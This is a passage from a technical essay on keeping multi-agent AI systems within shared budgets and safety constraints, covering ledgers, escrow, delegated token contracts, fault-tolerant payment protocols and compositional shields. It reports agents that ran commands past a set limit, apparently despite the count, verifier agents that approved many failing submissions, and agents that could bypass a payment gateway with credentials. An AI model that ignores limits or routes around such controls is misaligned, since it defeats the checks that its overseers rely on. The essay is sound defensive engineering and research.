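A *ledger* in this sense is a single record of the total, kept by software that must approve every payment before it takes effect. With a limit of 10, it works like this:

1. A asks to spend 6.
2. The ledger checks that 0 + 6 is at most 10, records the 6 and approves, all as one indivisible step.
3. B asks to spend 6. The ledger finds that 6 + 6 is more than 10 and refuses.
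4. B can ask for up to 4 instead.

Step 2 has to be indivisible, because otherwise the ledger could check B's request before recording A's payment. The harness that blocked the 21st command was this kind of ledger.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) gives a formal version of this case with the same limit. One agent has already spent 2, and a supervisor has given the other agent permission to act alone. When that agent spends 6, the supervisor does not see the payment, but an orchestrator, the component that coordinates the agents, checks it against the joint budget. A payment of 9 would fail the check because it would bring the total to 11, which is over the limit. The check therefore keeps the team within its limit without the supervisor having to review each payment.

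A ledger makes the whole allowance available to whichever agent needs it, but every payment has to wait for the ledger's response. If each response takes a fifth of a second, 20 commands wait four seconds in total, which hardly matters when each command runs for a minute. The delay would matter a great deal to agents that bid for advertising space thousands of times a second. The ledger is also a single point of failure, because agents that lose contact with it must either stop spending or risk going over the limit.

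### Escrow

*Escrow* divides the budget in advance into parts that each have one owner. The name comes from a method that the database researcher Patrick O'Neil published in 1986 for frequently updated totals, such as the number of items in stock. Without this method, a long transaction would lock the total and make other transactions wait until it finished. In O'Neil's method, an order for 6 of 10 items sets those 6 aside at once, and other orders can use the remaining 4. If the customer cancels, the 6 items go back. Later designs, including a type of record called a *bounded counter*, give each copy of the database its own share, which it can use without contacting the others.

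Suppose A and B are each allotted 5 of the 10. Each agent's software refuses any payment beyond its share, so the total cannot exceed 10. Neither agent has to wait for the other or for a ledger. But if both want to spend 6, neither can, although the budget could have paid for one of them.

Transfers reduce this waste. For A to get 1 more, the steps must come in this order:

1. A asks B for 1.
2. B lowers its own share from 5 to 4.
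3. B tells A, and A raises its share from 5 to 6.

If the message in step 3 gets lost, 1 unit is temporarily out of use, but the limit holds. If A raised its share before B lowered its own, a lost message could leave shares of 6 and 5, which add up to 11.

The next table compares the methods when each agent either gets everything it asks for or spends nothing.

| Situation | Ledger | Escrow, 5 each | Escrow with transfers |
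|---|---|---|---|
| A needs 4, B needs 4 | Both spend, 2 unused | Both spend, 2 unused | Both spend, 2 unused |
| A needs 6, B needs 3 | Both spend, 1 unused | Only B spends, 7 unused | Both spend, 1 unused |
| Both need 6 | One spends, 4 unused | Neither spends, 10 unused | One spends, 4 unused |
| Both need 4, but all connections are down | Neither spends, 10 unused | Both spend, 2 unused | Both spend, 2 unused |

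Transfers need a rule for who goes first. If A and B each give the other 1 at the same moment, both are back at 5, and they could repeat this forever, like the two copies of Call ASAP.

Heng tested escrow on the same budget task, giving the Executor 14 commands and the Verifier 6. None of the five teams overspent. They scored 0.960 on average and four passed outright, compared with 0.874 and two passes for teams with the ledger. The ledger teams also had to meet an extra condition before they could finish, so this does not establish that escrow is better. Heng also tried a cautious ledger, which blocked any command that would leave fewer than five remaining. It also prevented overspending, but always left at least a quarter of the allowance unused.

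The 20 commands were an easy case, because each command counts as exactly one. An agent often has to choose an action before it knows how much of the limit the action will use. Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026) studied a travel assistant with this problem in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*. One program plans the sights and another chooses flights and hotels, both from the same budget. A third program handles packing and has its own limits. A plan counted as acceptable if it had at least a 90% chance of staying within the budget.

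Each program kept to its own constraints, but when they ran one after another, they broke a shared limit in 20.7% of the budgeted requests for which an acceptable plan existed. Dividing the budget in advance worked only when the shares were right. When the budget was at most 10% above the smallest workable amount, reserving 5% of it for sights led to overspending in 1% of requests, while reserving 30% led to overspending in 43%.

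Dev and colleagues then built a joint check. It simulates the total cost from a single model in which flight, hotel and ticket prices rise and fall together, and tests each finished plan on new simulated prices. Every plan that passed the check was acceptable in an independent simulation, but that simulation used the same price model. If prices varied 25% more than the model assumed, only 0.7% of the plans still had the required 90% chance. A joint check therefore depends on its world model, as a local guarantee does.

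Escrow and ledgers become more complicated when agents pass part of their budget to other agents, crash halfway through a payment, or receive a bill late.

### Why thinking harder cannot replace missing information

Heng argues from a theorem about missing information that neither a better model nor a manager agent removes the underlying problem. Which actions are valid depends on the true state of the world, and several states may look the same to an agent. According to the theorem, the agent can always choose a valid action exactly when, for every observation, all the states that would produce it have at least one valid action in common.

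The proof starts from the fact that an agent with a fixed way of choosing takes the same action in every state that looks the same to it. If its choice is always valid, that action must be valid in all of those states. Conversely, if the states behind each observation share a valid action, the agent can take that action whenever it makes that observation.

Choosing at random does not help much. Suppose k states look the same to the agent and no action is valid in more than one of them. The agent's probabilities of acting correctly in each state add up to at most 1, so in at least one state it acts correctly no more than 1/k of the time.

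Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which three teams repeatedly changed a shared setting. The agent read a log of 60 events and had to name the current version, which it did correctly every time when the last event was visible. When that event was hidden, three versions fitted the log equally well, so guessing would be right about 13 times in 40. The agent scored between 12 and 17 out of 40 whether it reasoned more, had a second agent as a reviewer, or took a majority vote over five attempts. One sentence stating the current version brought the score back to 40.

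A follow-up by Heng with two Claude models gave a similar result. When the event was hidden, the smaller model, Haiku 5.5, did worse than guessing because it nearly always answered as if the event had changed nothing.

A manager agent is subject to the same limit. The messages it receives from the other agents can contain only what those agents have observed or inferred from their observations, so discussion cannot settle a question that their combined observations leave open.

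### How far the theorem applies to budgets

An agent is rarely forced to overspend in this way. Suppose B knows only that it has spent nothing itself. B may spend up to 10 if A has also spent nothing and up to 4 if A has spent 6, but must spend nothing if A has spent 10. Spending nothing is valid in all these cases, so B can always stay within the limit. Heng acknowledges that the impossibility disappears when such a cautious action is always valid. An agent that lacks information about a shared budget therefore cannot be sure of both staying within the limit and using what is left.

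The theorem also does not explain why four of the five teams with a live count exceeded the limit, because those teams had the information. Simultaneous commands don't explain much of the excess either. If three agents each check the count before every command, they can exceed the limit of 20 by at most two, which happens when all three see 19 at the same moment. The median team with a live count ran 29 commands, so at least some agents must have kept running commands without checking the count or despite what it showed.

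The agents may never have run commands simultaneously. In the version of TeamBench that Kim and colleagues published, only the Executor can run commands. Heng's version must have been different, since the escrow gave six commands to the Verifier, but the Executor may still have run most of them. If so, the experiment mainly shows one agent ignoring a limit and is weak evidence for the proof about A and B.

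In the ordinary teams, the limit also may not have reached the Executor. Kim and colleagues found that, on average, only 21% of the key terms in the Planner's messages reappeared in the Executor's commands and their results. This figure understates how much of the messages got through, because an Executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words.

A better model might therefore have prevented most of the overspending in Heng's experiment by stopping when the count reached 20. Heng used one model for all the budget runs, so those runs do not test this. Even perfectly obedient agents could go over the limit by one or two commands if they acted at the same time, and preventing that requires a ledger or escrow.

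Dev and colleagues provide some evidence about stronger models in a manager's position. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and a Gemini 4 model the travel programs as tools and made each responsible for the whole plan. Between 15% and 30% of the plans broke the budget rule, but nearly all of these had a 10% to 11% chance of overspending, just above the 10% the rule allowed. The models had adjusted their plans to fit one set of simulated prices, and the plans did slightly worse on new prices. A verifier that reused the original prices made almost no difference.

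A manager agent can protect a budget if it can block payments and the other agents' reports are complete and up to date, because it then only has to add up the spending. But in TeamBench, the Verifiers, whose job was to reject bad work, approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic grading, not counting runs in which they gave no verdict. A manager that approves payments one at a time without mistakes does the same job as a ledger, but a few lines of ordinary software can add up the payments faster and more reliably.

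## Software for keeping delegated budgets within their total

In late 2025, two of the four AI agents in a research system got stuck in a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and it cost $47,000. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with this incident. A spending limit on each agent would have ended the loop early. Spending is harder to control when an agent divides its budget among other agents, which may divide their shares again, because the software must then keep the combined spending of all the agents within the original amount.

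### Parts that add up to no more than the whole

Ye and Tan give each agent a contract that sets out its task, its tools, its deadline and what counts as success. The contract also limits each resource the agent may use, such as web searches, dollars or tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies charge). An agent can issue contracts to helpers, provided that

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ≤ R

where R is the agent's own limit and R₁ to Rₖ are the limits of its k helpers. The rule applies to every resource and at every level. If an agent with 100,000 tokens gives a helper 60,000, that helper can pass on at most 60,000. This is escrow, extended to agents that hand on part of their share.

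The test covered 50 research topics. For each, one agent gathered material, a second analysed it and a third wrote the report, and the three shared a budget of 100,000 tokens. The allocations never added up to more than the total. This is weak evidence, because the software checks the sum whenever it issues a contract, so a violation would have meant a bug in simple addition. In a more informative run, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it.

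The rule limits what agents receive, but an agent can use more than it received. The software receives the token count for a call to an AI model only when the call ends, so it can refuse the next call but cannot cut the current one short. If the other two agents in that run had limits of 30,000 tokens each and used them fully, the allocations would add up to exactly 100,000 tokens and the consumption to 116,000.

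If the software checks usage after each call and no call can use more than m tokens, an agent can exceed its limit by at most m, and n agents can together exceed the total by at most n × m. With three agents and calls of up to 16,000 tokens, the most they can exceed the total by is 48,000 tokens. Telling the agents how much they have left may reduce the excess, but Ye and Tan treat this as a best effort because models often ignore tight limits in their instructions.

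The rule also leaves out what the parent uses itself. A parent that gives away all 100,000 tokens and then uses 10,000 to combine the results has overspent, although its contracts were in order. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for such costs. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) instead counts the parent's own use in the rule, so that this use plus the helpers' budgets must fit within the parent's budget. It then proves that the whole tree stays within the original budget, working up from the bottom:

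1. An agent without helpers uses at most its own budget.
2. Suppose the same is true of each helper together with everything below it. The parent and all its helpers then use at most the parent's own use plus the helpers' budgets.
3. By the rule, that sum is at most the parent's budget.

Step 1 assumes that no agent overspends its own budget, but the agent with 56,000 tokens did. The proof relies on a tracker in the software to enforce this assumption. To enforce it, a tracker has to reserve enough of the budget for a call before the call begins.

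These limits don't necessarily make the work much worse. In another of Ye and Tan's tests, on 70 programming problems, contracts cut average use from about 34,600 tokens to 3,500. The share of problems solved fell from 60% to 53%, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Sixty-three overruns

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, looked for budget failures in the public bug reports of 21 open-source projects for building AI agents. Each project had at least 1,000 GitHub stars and either offered a budget setting or had a report about excessive costs. Khan searched the reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept those that described a loss, a specific cause or a developer's admission that the problem existed. This left 110 entries from 2023 to 2026. Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, and most of the others are feature requests and gaps that developers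 acknowledged.

The sums were usually small. One user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, spent $235 in four days, and the largest reported loss was about $2,150. Retry loops were the most common problem, with 27 entries. Another 11 involved a parent agent that divided work among several others.

Khan chose projects partly because they had such failures, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. It also leaves out closed products and anything companies did not disclose. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without regard to costs and found likely cases in 12, though only one person judged them.

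A second person sorted the main catalogue without seeing Khan's labels. The two agreed well on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a developer's admission or a feature request, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the causes was only 0.44, so the counts of 27 and 11 are rough. The figure of 63 comes from a further grouping by Khan that the second person did not score.

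### One budget, three workers

Khan reproduced the failure that can arise when a parent gives the same budget to several workers. The budget was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Three workers each had one call to make to an AI model. The program estimated that each call would cost 31 units, but the real cost was 23.

1. The first worker sees that nothing has been spent. Its estimate of 31 fits within 60, so it sends its request and waits for the model.
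2. While it waits, the program runs the second worker and then the third. Neither sees any spending yet, so both also send their requests.
3. The three answers arrive, and the workers record a total of 69 units.

This is the same mistake that let two agents spend 12 units from a budget of 10, but here it occurs inside a single program whose steps look sequential in the code. The usual remedy is a *lock*, which lets only one worker at a time check the budget and reserve its share. It works if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere the program spends money.

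Khan's alternative makes the mistake impossible to write. Before a program runs, a compiler translates it and checks what the program does with each value. If a value has an *affine type*, the program may use it at most once. The programming language Rust treats most values this way unless the programmer allows copying. In simplified form:

```
let (rest, share) = budget.split(20);
start_worker(share);
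start_worker(share);     // rejected: the first worker already has "share"
start_worker(budget);    // rejected: "budget" was used up by the split
```

If `share` were an ordinary number, the second and third lines would both run, and both workers would receive the same 20 units. With the affine type, the program doesn't compile. "At most once" also allows a worker to finish without spending its share, which is safe because an unused share can only lower the total spent.

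Khan ran each version 30 times with a Claude model.

| Version | Budget | Calls made per run | Units spent per run | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Affine budget, split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Affine budget, split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan set the model to answer the same way each time, so the runs were nearly identical and amount to one demonstration of each version rather than 30 independent tests. The affine version stayed within 60 units by doing nothing, because each worker's share of 20 was less than the estimate of 31. With 100 units, it let all three workers proceed, but the version without a lock would have done the same, and 69 units would still have been within the limit.

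Khan wrote the faulty program in Rust in three ways and the compiler rejected all of them, which is the stronger evidence for the affine version. Khan does not argue that affine types limit spending better than a correct counter, and for a single agent, a four-line Python counter did equally well. The types protect against a programmer who forgets the lock. Most of the 21 projects in the catalogue can't get this protection because they use Python, which has no affine types, and none is written in Rust.

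### The cost of reserving in advance

Both the lock and the affine budget keep spending within the limit by reserving the estimated cost before each call and returning any unused amount afterwards. The estimate has to be high enough to cover the worst case. Khan's default method bases it on the length of the request plus a safety margin, and assumes the longest answer the call permits. On average it reserved 6.2 times what the calls cost, though the median was 2.5 times. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would spend $500 but need about $3,000 available. Over-reserving matters most to customers who pay in advance.

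High estimates also stop work that the budget could have paid for. In the experiment with three workers, the lock allowed only one call because two estimates of 31 add up to 62, although two calls would have cost 46. In a trial with an existing Rust framework for agents, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a budget of 5 cents. The software allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, and the agent spent 4.04 cents. The remaining money would have paid for about five more tasks at the average price, but it was less than the amount the software reserves for one task.

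Better estimates reduce the waste. A method that learns from earlier calls brought the median estimate down to 2.1 times the real cost. Asking the AI company to count the tokens beforehand brought it close to the real cost, but added one to two seconds to each call.

Khan leaves several parts of the guarantee unproved. The compiler checks the program as written, but Khan has not proved that the translated program always behaves the same way, although no run of it exceeded a budget. The limit also depends on the AI company accurately reporting spending after each call. In 1,000 simulated sessions with a company that reported only half the true use, 666 went over budget without the software detecting it. When the company reported only a fifth of it, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the record with the real bill after every third call reduced that average to 23%.

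Reasoning models are a further exception. Before they answer, they produce hidden text that customers pay for but that the limit on answer length does not cover. Khan lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in this group and advises users to rely first on the controls these companies provide. Finally, the affine budget exists inside one running program. Agents on different computers have to pass their shares in messages, which can get lost.

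### Two permitted payments that become three

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this case. In its main example, a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and delegates one to each of two workers, A and B.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The program in charge of A waits for a while, concludes that A has failed, and returns A's unit to the coordinator.
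4. The coordinator gives the unit to B, which makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment, which was only slow, goes through.

Three payments have now left the account, although the allocations never added up to more than two and no worker spent a unit it did not hold. The error is in step 3, where the program treats the lack of a reply as proof that no payment happened. Waiting longer does not fix this, because until a reply arrives, the program cannot tell a payment that never happened from one whose reply is still on its way.

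Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore keeps an uncertain payment charged. Neither the passage of time nor the worker's failure makes its unit available again. The table compares the two ways of keeping the ledger.

| Event | Refund after waiting | Uncertain payments stay charged |
|---|---|---|
| B pays | 1 available, 1 spent | 1 available, 1 spent |
| A sends its request | 1 reserved, 1 spent | 1 uncertain, 1 spent |
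| The wait for A's reply ends | 1 available, 1 spent | 1 uncertain, 1 spent |
| B asks to pay again | Allowed: 2 spent | Refused: 1 uncertain, 1 spent |
| A's payment goes through | 2 spent, but 3 payments made | 2 spent, 2 payments made |

Both ledgers add up to two in every row, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would approve the first ledger while the account was one payment short.

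### Two equations instead of one

The protocol has to satisfy two conditions for this reason. Zhu and Wang call the first *ledger conservation*:

Available + In transit + Reserved + Quarantined + Committed + Forfeited = Issued

Every unit of the original budget is in exactly one of these categories. A unit in transit is moving from one agent to another, and neither can spend it. A reserved unit belongs to a payment that the agent has not yet sent. A quarantined unit belongs to a payment that may have been sent, and a committed unit belongs to one that the recipient has confirmed. The operator can declare a unit forfeited if nobody can find out what happened to it.

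The second condition, *effect conservation*, connects the ledger to the outside world:

∀ι ∈ Obs, ∃! o : Covered(ι, o), and Exposure ≤ B

Obs is the set of payments that have actually happened, as recorded by the *gateway*, the software that every payment must pass through. The first part means that each payment ι has exactly one ledger entry o that accounts for it. Zhu and Wang also require that no entry account for two payments. B is the budget, and Exposure is all confirmed charges plus the highest possible charges for payments that are still uncertain or forfeited. In the example with a refund, A's late payment has no entry of its own, because its unit was already spent on B's second payment. The first condition holds and the second fails.

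A quarantined unit can become available again only with proof that the payment did not happen and never will. A reply of "no record of this payment" is not enough, because the request might still be in transit. The gateway must first block the request permanently, then confirm that it had not already accepted it. Without this proof or a receipt, the unit stays locked, possibly forever.

The recipient must therefore carry out a repeated request only once, keep a record that others can query, and be able to block old requests. If a payment service only sends receipts, the protocol still prevents overspending, but a lost receipt can lock up money permanently. If the only evidence is an agent's own report, the ledger still adds up but may not match what was actually paid.

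Delegated budgets can be double-counted when branches of work rejoin. Suppose two workers pass their results to the same reviewer, and each reports that 5 units remain. If these are the same 5 units, a reviewer that adds the figures will count 10. The protocol therefore tracks which units each agent holds as well as how many. It combines two shares only if they have no units in common, and it cancels the old shares in the same step.

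### Why separated agents cannot share the last unit

If a network failure separates two groups of agents, each can keep spending the shares it already holds. But suppose both groups knew before the failure that one unit, owned by neither, remained. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can leave both groups free to use such a unit and also guarantee that only one of them does.

1. If only p receives a request for the unit, p must approve it, because the rule is that each group can act without contacting the other.
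2. If only q receives a request, q must approve it for the same reason.
3. Now suppose both receive requests. What p knows is exactly what it knew in step 1, so it approves. What q knows is exactly what it knew in step 2, so it approves too. One unit has paid for two payments.

Deciding at random cannot guarantee that spending stays within the total, since both groups might approve. Escrow avoids the conflict by giving the unit to one group before the failure, so the other group must refuse.

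### What Zhu and Wang checked

The general proofs are written by hand and cover budgets of any size. To look for mistakes, Zhu and Wang also ran a model checker on small versions of the protocol. For the main version, with two units and two agents, it checked all 16,592 reachable states and found no violation. When they put back the refund after waiting, the checker found the failure within a few steps, which shows that the search could detect this error.

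The search was less thorough than the number of states suggests. The main model assigns each unit exactly one place, so it cannot represent a unit that two agents hold at once, and its check that the units add up could hardly fail. A second model, which covers splitting and combining shares, can represent duplicates but has only 21 states.

Zhu and Wang also built a working prototype with two databases and shut down its processes at awkward moments, nine times across ten scenarios. A separate checking program found no violation. The prototype handles payments but does not transfer shares between separate databases or combine them, so the evidence for delegation itself comes from the proofs and the small models. All the tests used scripted events instead of AI agents. This is reasonable because the protocol does not rely on agents behaving well, but the tests do not show how much money would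 be held in quarantine during real use.

### Which harms can have a budget

Money is the easiest thing to budget. Zhu and Wang also mention limits on changes to live systems, on disclosures to a particular recipient and on "risk units". They leave whoever deploys the agents to define a risk unit, which is the hardest part for many harms. Whether a budget can limit a harm depends on three requirements.

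**The budgeted quantity must have a known maximum before each action.** The software has to reserve the most an action could use, so it can't keep spending within the total if a seller can add charges afterwards. The quantity must also track the harm. An agent with permission for 20 changes to a live system can use one of them to delete a customer database, and the ledger will correctly show 19 left. If other software ensures that no change affects more than 50 customers, the same budget limits the damage to 1,000 customers.

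**The joint harm must never exceed the sum of the charges.** The sum can overestimate the harm, just as the basic composition rule for differential privacy gives only an upper limit on the total privacy loss. The requirement is not met when harmless capabilities combine into a harmful one, as in the payroll leak.

**Every action must pass through a gateway that can block it.** An agent that holds the password to a cloud account can bypass the gateway, and so can a tool that calls a second tool without disclosing it. Zhu and Wang's guarantee about real payments does not cover these routes. A company can close them by keeping passwords away from agents and restricting the agents' network access, but the ledger cannot detect any that remain open.

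The table applies these requirements to some of the earlier cases.

| Harm | Known maximum per action | Sum limits the joint harm | Point that can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overspending an account | Yes, if the seller cannot charge more than the approved amount | Yes | Yes, the payment service |
| Loss of privacy from published statistics | Yes, ε | Yes | Only within one organisation or device |
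| Too many robotaxis in a blacked-out district | Yes, one car | Yes, for the number of cars | Yes, the operator |
| Data centres leaving the grid together | Yes, each site's demand | Yes, for the megawatts lost | No, each site disconnects itself |
| Leaking the payroll through two harmless capabilities | No | No | Yes, but it would need to recognise the combination |

Even a harm that meets all three requirements needs one budget for the whole group. Suppose two managers each issue agents a $500 grant from an account that should lose no more than $500 in total. Both ledgers can be free of errors while the account loses $1,000. Zhu and Wang propose that the issuer divide the total among its grants before handing them out, which requires an issuer with authority over every agent that draws on the total.

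## Proving a property of a whole team from proofs about its members

A ledger can keep a total within a limit, but many requirements on a group don't involve a total. A budget would not have kept the two warehouse robots from colliding, for instance. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a more general method. An engineer proves each component correct under stated assumptions about the others, then proves that the others meet those assumptions. In the robots' case, nobody proved that each robot met the assumptions made about it.

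### The composition rule

The method goes back to 1981. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, used a pair of assertions to specify each process in a network whose processes communicate only through messages. Jones (1981), in *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*, dealt with parallel tasks that interfere by changing the same variables. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, later stated a rule that applies to programs in any language and to circuits.

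In their notation, component i guarantees Mᵢ as long as its environment satisfies the assumption Eᵢ. The other components are part of that environment. The engineer wants to show that the whole group guarantees M as long as the world outside the group satisfies E. The rule asks for three proofs:

1. Each component guarantees Mᵢ under its assumption Eᵢ.
2. If the outside world satisfies E and every component keeps its guarantee, then every assumption Eᵢ holds.
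3. If every component keeps its guarantee, then M holds.

Item 1 is the local guarantee each maker already has. Item 2 rules out broken assumptions, and item 3 rules out uncovered outcomes, at least for harms described in M.

In the warehouse aisle, item 2 fails because each robot drives faster than the other's proof assumes. An engineer who tried to prove item 2 would find the problem while writing the proof. One repair is to redo each proof for obstacles that move at up to 2 m/s, the robots' own speed. A robot needs 1.5 seconds and 2 m to stop, and an obstacle can cover 3 m in that time, so the robot has to react when the obstacle is 5 m away instead of 3.5 m. Two robots that meet then stop 1 m apart. In the corridor with the fire exit, item 3 fails because the two robots' width limits do not guarantee a clear passage.

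### When circular assumptions prove something false

The repair in the aisle is simple because a robot can keep to its speed limit whatever the other robot does. But often each component can keep its guarantee only if the other does too. The rule is then circular, because it uses the guarantees to prove the assumptions they depend on.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use a small example to show that such reasoning is only sometimes valid. Process C holds a number c and process D holds a number d, both starting at 0. C repeatedly copies d into c, and D repeatedly copies c into d.

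- C guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0. D guarantees the reverse. The rule concludes that both numbers are always 0, which is true.
- C guarantees that c eventually becomes 1, assuming that d eventually becomes 1. D guarantees the reverse. The rule concludes that both numbers eventually become 1, which is false, because they stay at 0 forever.

"Always 0" is a safety property, so any violation has a first moment. Suppose c is the first number to change. Until then d was 0, so C broke its guarantee while its assumption still held, which contradicts the proof about C. This argument doesn't work for "Eventually 1", because C and D can wait for each other forever without either breaking its guarantee. Similarly, a team of agents may do nothing if each promises to do its part only once the others have done theirs.

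The 1995 paper builds the solution into the meaning of a guarantee. If the environment has satisfied E up to some moment, the component must satisfy M up to that moment and for one step more. For two components whose guarantees imply each other's assumptions, the circle then becomes an ordinary step-by-step proof:

1. Both guarantees hold at the start.
2. Suppose both have held up to some moment. Then both assumptions have held up to that moment too.
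3. Each component therefore keeps its guarantee for one more step, and the argument repeats from there.

This works when the assumptions are safety properties. A component may also guarantee that something eventually happens, but the proof of another component's assumption cannot rely on that guarantee.

Even with safety properties, a careless version of the rule can prove false conclusions. Let P be "nobody in this building drives faster than 1 m/s". Every robot, however fast, satisfies "if P, then P". If P could serve as both the assumption and the guarantee, the rule would prove that any two robots keep to 1 m/s. The 1993 theorem prevents this by requiring that an assumption restrict only what others do, and a guarantee only what the component itself does. The one-step condition also prevents it, because the first robot to speed fails to keep P for one step longer than P has already held.

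These conditions are easy to get wrong. In a note on *Composing Specifications*, Lamport recalls that he and Abadi several times convinced themselves of incorrect results, and found the errors only when they tried to write fully structured proofs. Namjoshi and Trefler's *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several sound circular rules cannot prove every true property of a group, and gives one that can. Splitting a proof is not always worth the trouble, as the title of Lamport's later paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* suggests, but it helps when each component needs to assume only something simple about the others.

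### Shields for cars that learn

A learning agent has no fixed behaviour for the engineer to analyse. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) therefore applies the method to *shields*, software that blocks any action that could lead to a violation in the agent's current situation. The agent can learn any behaviour that uses only the remaining actions, so the guarantee holds during and after training.

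The main test was a line of ten simulated cars. The front car speeds up and slows down at random, and a separate agent controls each of the other nine. Each agent chooses once a second whether to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. It knows only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

A car in the middle cannot guarantee this alone. If the car behind hits it, both come to a standstill, and it can no longer control the gap ahead. Its shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not hit it. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. That shield guarantees that the rearmost car will not hit the next one, which is what the next car's shield assumes. The next car's shield then does the same for the car ahead of it, and so on up the line. The argument is not circular, because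 each car relies only on cars further back.

Local shields took far less computation than a single shield for the whole group, which must cover every combination of speeds and gaps. For only three cars, the researchers stopped computing the group shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap cut to 50 metres, the group shield took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for local shields. For the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use a copy of it. Using copies made this proof easier because the engineer had included the other copies in the assumptions.

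Each run's score was the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds, so a lower score is better. Cars that acted at random scored about 71,900. Shielded agents that learned one after another got down to about 26,400, with no observed violations. Unshielded agents, trained using a standard method called MAPPO with a penalty for unsafe states, often scored above 100,000 because of the penalties. But the best of these policies scored about 16,900 because its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash.

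In the second test, ten agents ran the tanks of a chemical plant. No tank could overflow, and the two tanks that supplied customers could not run empty. One of those two could not meet this second requirement alone because its outside supplier delivered too little. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required that none of the ten tanks run empty, so each agent could rely on the tanks that fed its own. Computing the shields took less than a second, and the trained agents with shields had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best agents without them.

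### What local shields forbid

The stricter rule for the plant also forbids harmless situations, such as an empty tank near the start of the network while the customers' tanks are full. A shield for the whole group could allow these. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that such a shield may permit more, but they could not compute one for ten cars or for the plant, so we cannot tell from their results how much performance is lost by using local shields. The gap between 26,400 and 16,900 does not measure this loss either, because the agents without shields took risks that any shield would forbid.

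*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) isolates the loss in a small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only when both choose 1.

| Type of shield | Combinations allowed (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|
| One shield for the group | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Local shields without assumptions | (0, 0) |
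| Local shields, agent 2 promises always to choose 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) |

Without assumptions about each other, neither agent may ever choose 1, because the other might choose it at the same moment. If the second agent promises not to choose 1, the first can choose it safely. This promise allows the team's best result if that result is (1, 0), but it rules out (0, 1). Escrow involves the same tradeoff when it gives the last unit of a budget to one owner.

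Brorholt and colleagues wrote such promises by hand, and call finding them "an art". Adalat and colleagues search for them automatically. Their software goes through a limited list of possible sets of promises, one promise per agent, and checks each set as a whole:

1. Confirm that the promises together imply the group's specification.
2. Start with every possible state of the group, and discard those in which an agent has already broken its promise.
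3. Discard any state from which the agents cannot be given separate lists of permitted actions such that every combination leads to a remaining state.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing more drops out. If the starting state is still there, the promises are certified.

This procedure checks all the promises together, so they can depend on each other in a circle. During training, the software tries out the certified sets of promises and favours those that earn the team more reward. Every certified set is safe, so a poor choice can only reduce performance.

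In one of the six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. Local shields without assumptions had to keep the runner away from the doors, because a holder might step off. Once the holders promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can pass. In three of the environments, including this one, no set of local shields without assumptions could enforce the chosen specification. Where such shields existed, adding the promises brought the team's reward closer to that of a centrally controlled team. However, the check runs over the combined states of all the agents, a kind of computation that Brorholt and colleagues had avoided.

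### Votes and a shared condition

Shields suit agents that choose from a short list of actions whose effects an engineer can model. Agents that write code or negotiate with suppliers have no such list. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (B. Gopinath, November 2026) presents a construction that treats agents as black boxes and checks the changes they propose.

Each component has a condition that its state must always meet and a rule for acceptable steps. It votes for or against every joint step that affects it. A parent commits a joint step only if all its children vote for it and the parent's own conditions on their combined state hold. The parent may also allow a child to take some steps alone. From outside, a parent and its children look like a single component, so a team can be a member of a larger team.

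Gopinath's main theorem gives conditions under which a hierarchy of any depth meets the specification at its top. Every component at the bottom must meet its own specification and vote only for steps that follow its rule and preserve its condition. Every parent's shared condition must survive both joint steps and steps that children take alone, and each parent together with its children must meet the specification it presents to the level above. The engineer can therefore check each parent against its children's specifications without considering how the children work inside. Gopinath wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof.

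A stronger result for teams of AI agents requires no assumptions about how the agents behave. Their work remains tentative until it meets the shared condition, so the condition holds even if the agents make mistakes or conspire.

### A limit that held and an approval that did not

The example with a joint budget of 10 shows what this guarantee covers and what it leaves out. The supervisor in that example has its own stricter rule and signs only totals of 5 or less.

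| Event | Total spent | Total in the supervisor's record | Within the limit of 10 | Supervisor would sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team spends 2, and the second agent gets permission to act alone | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
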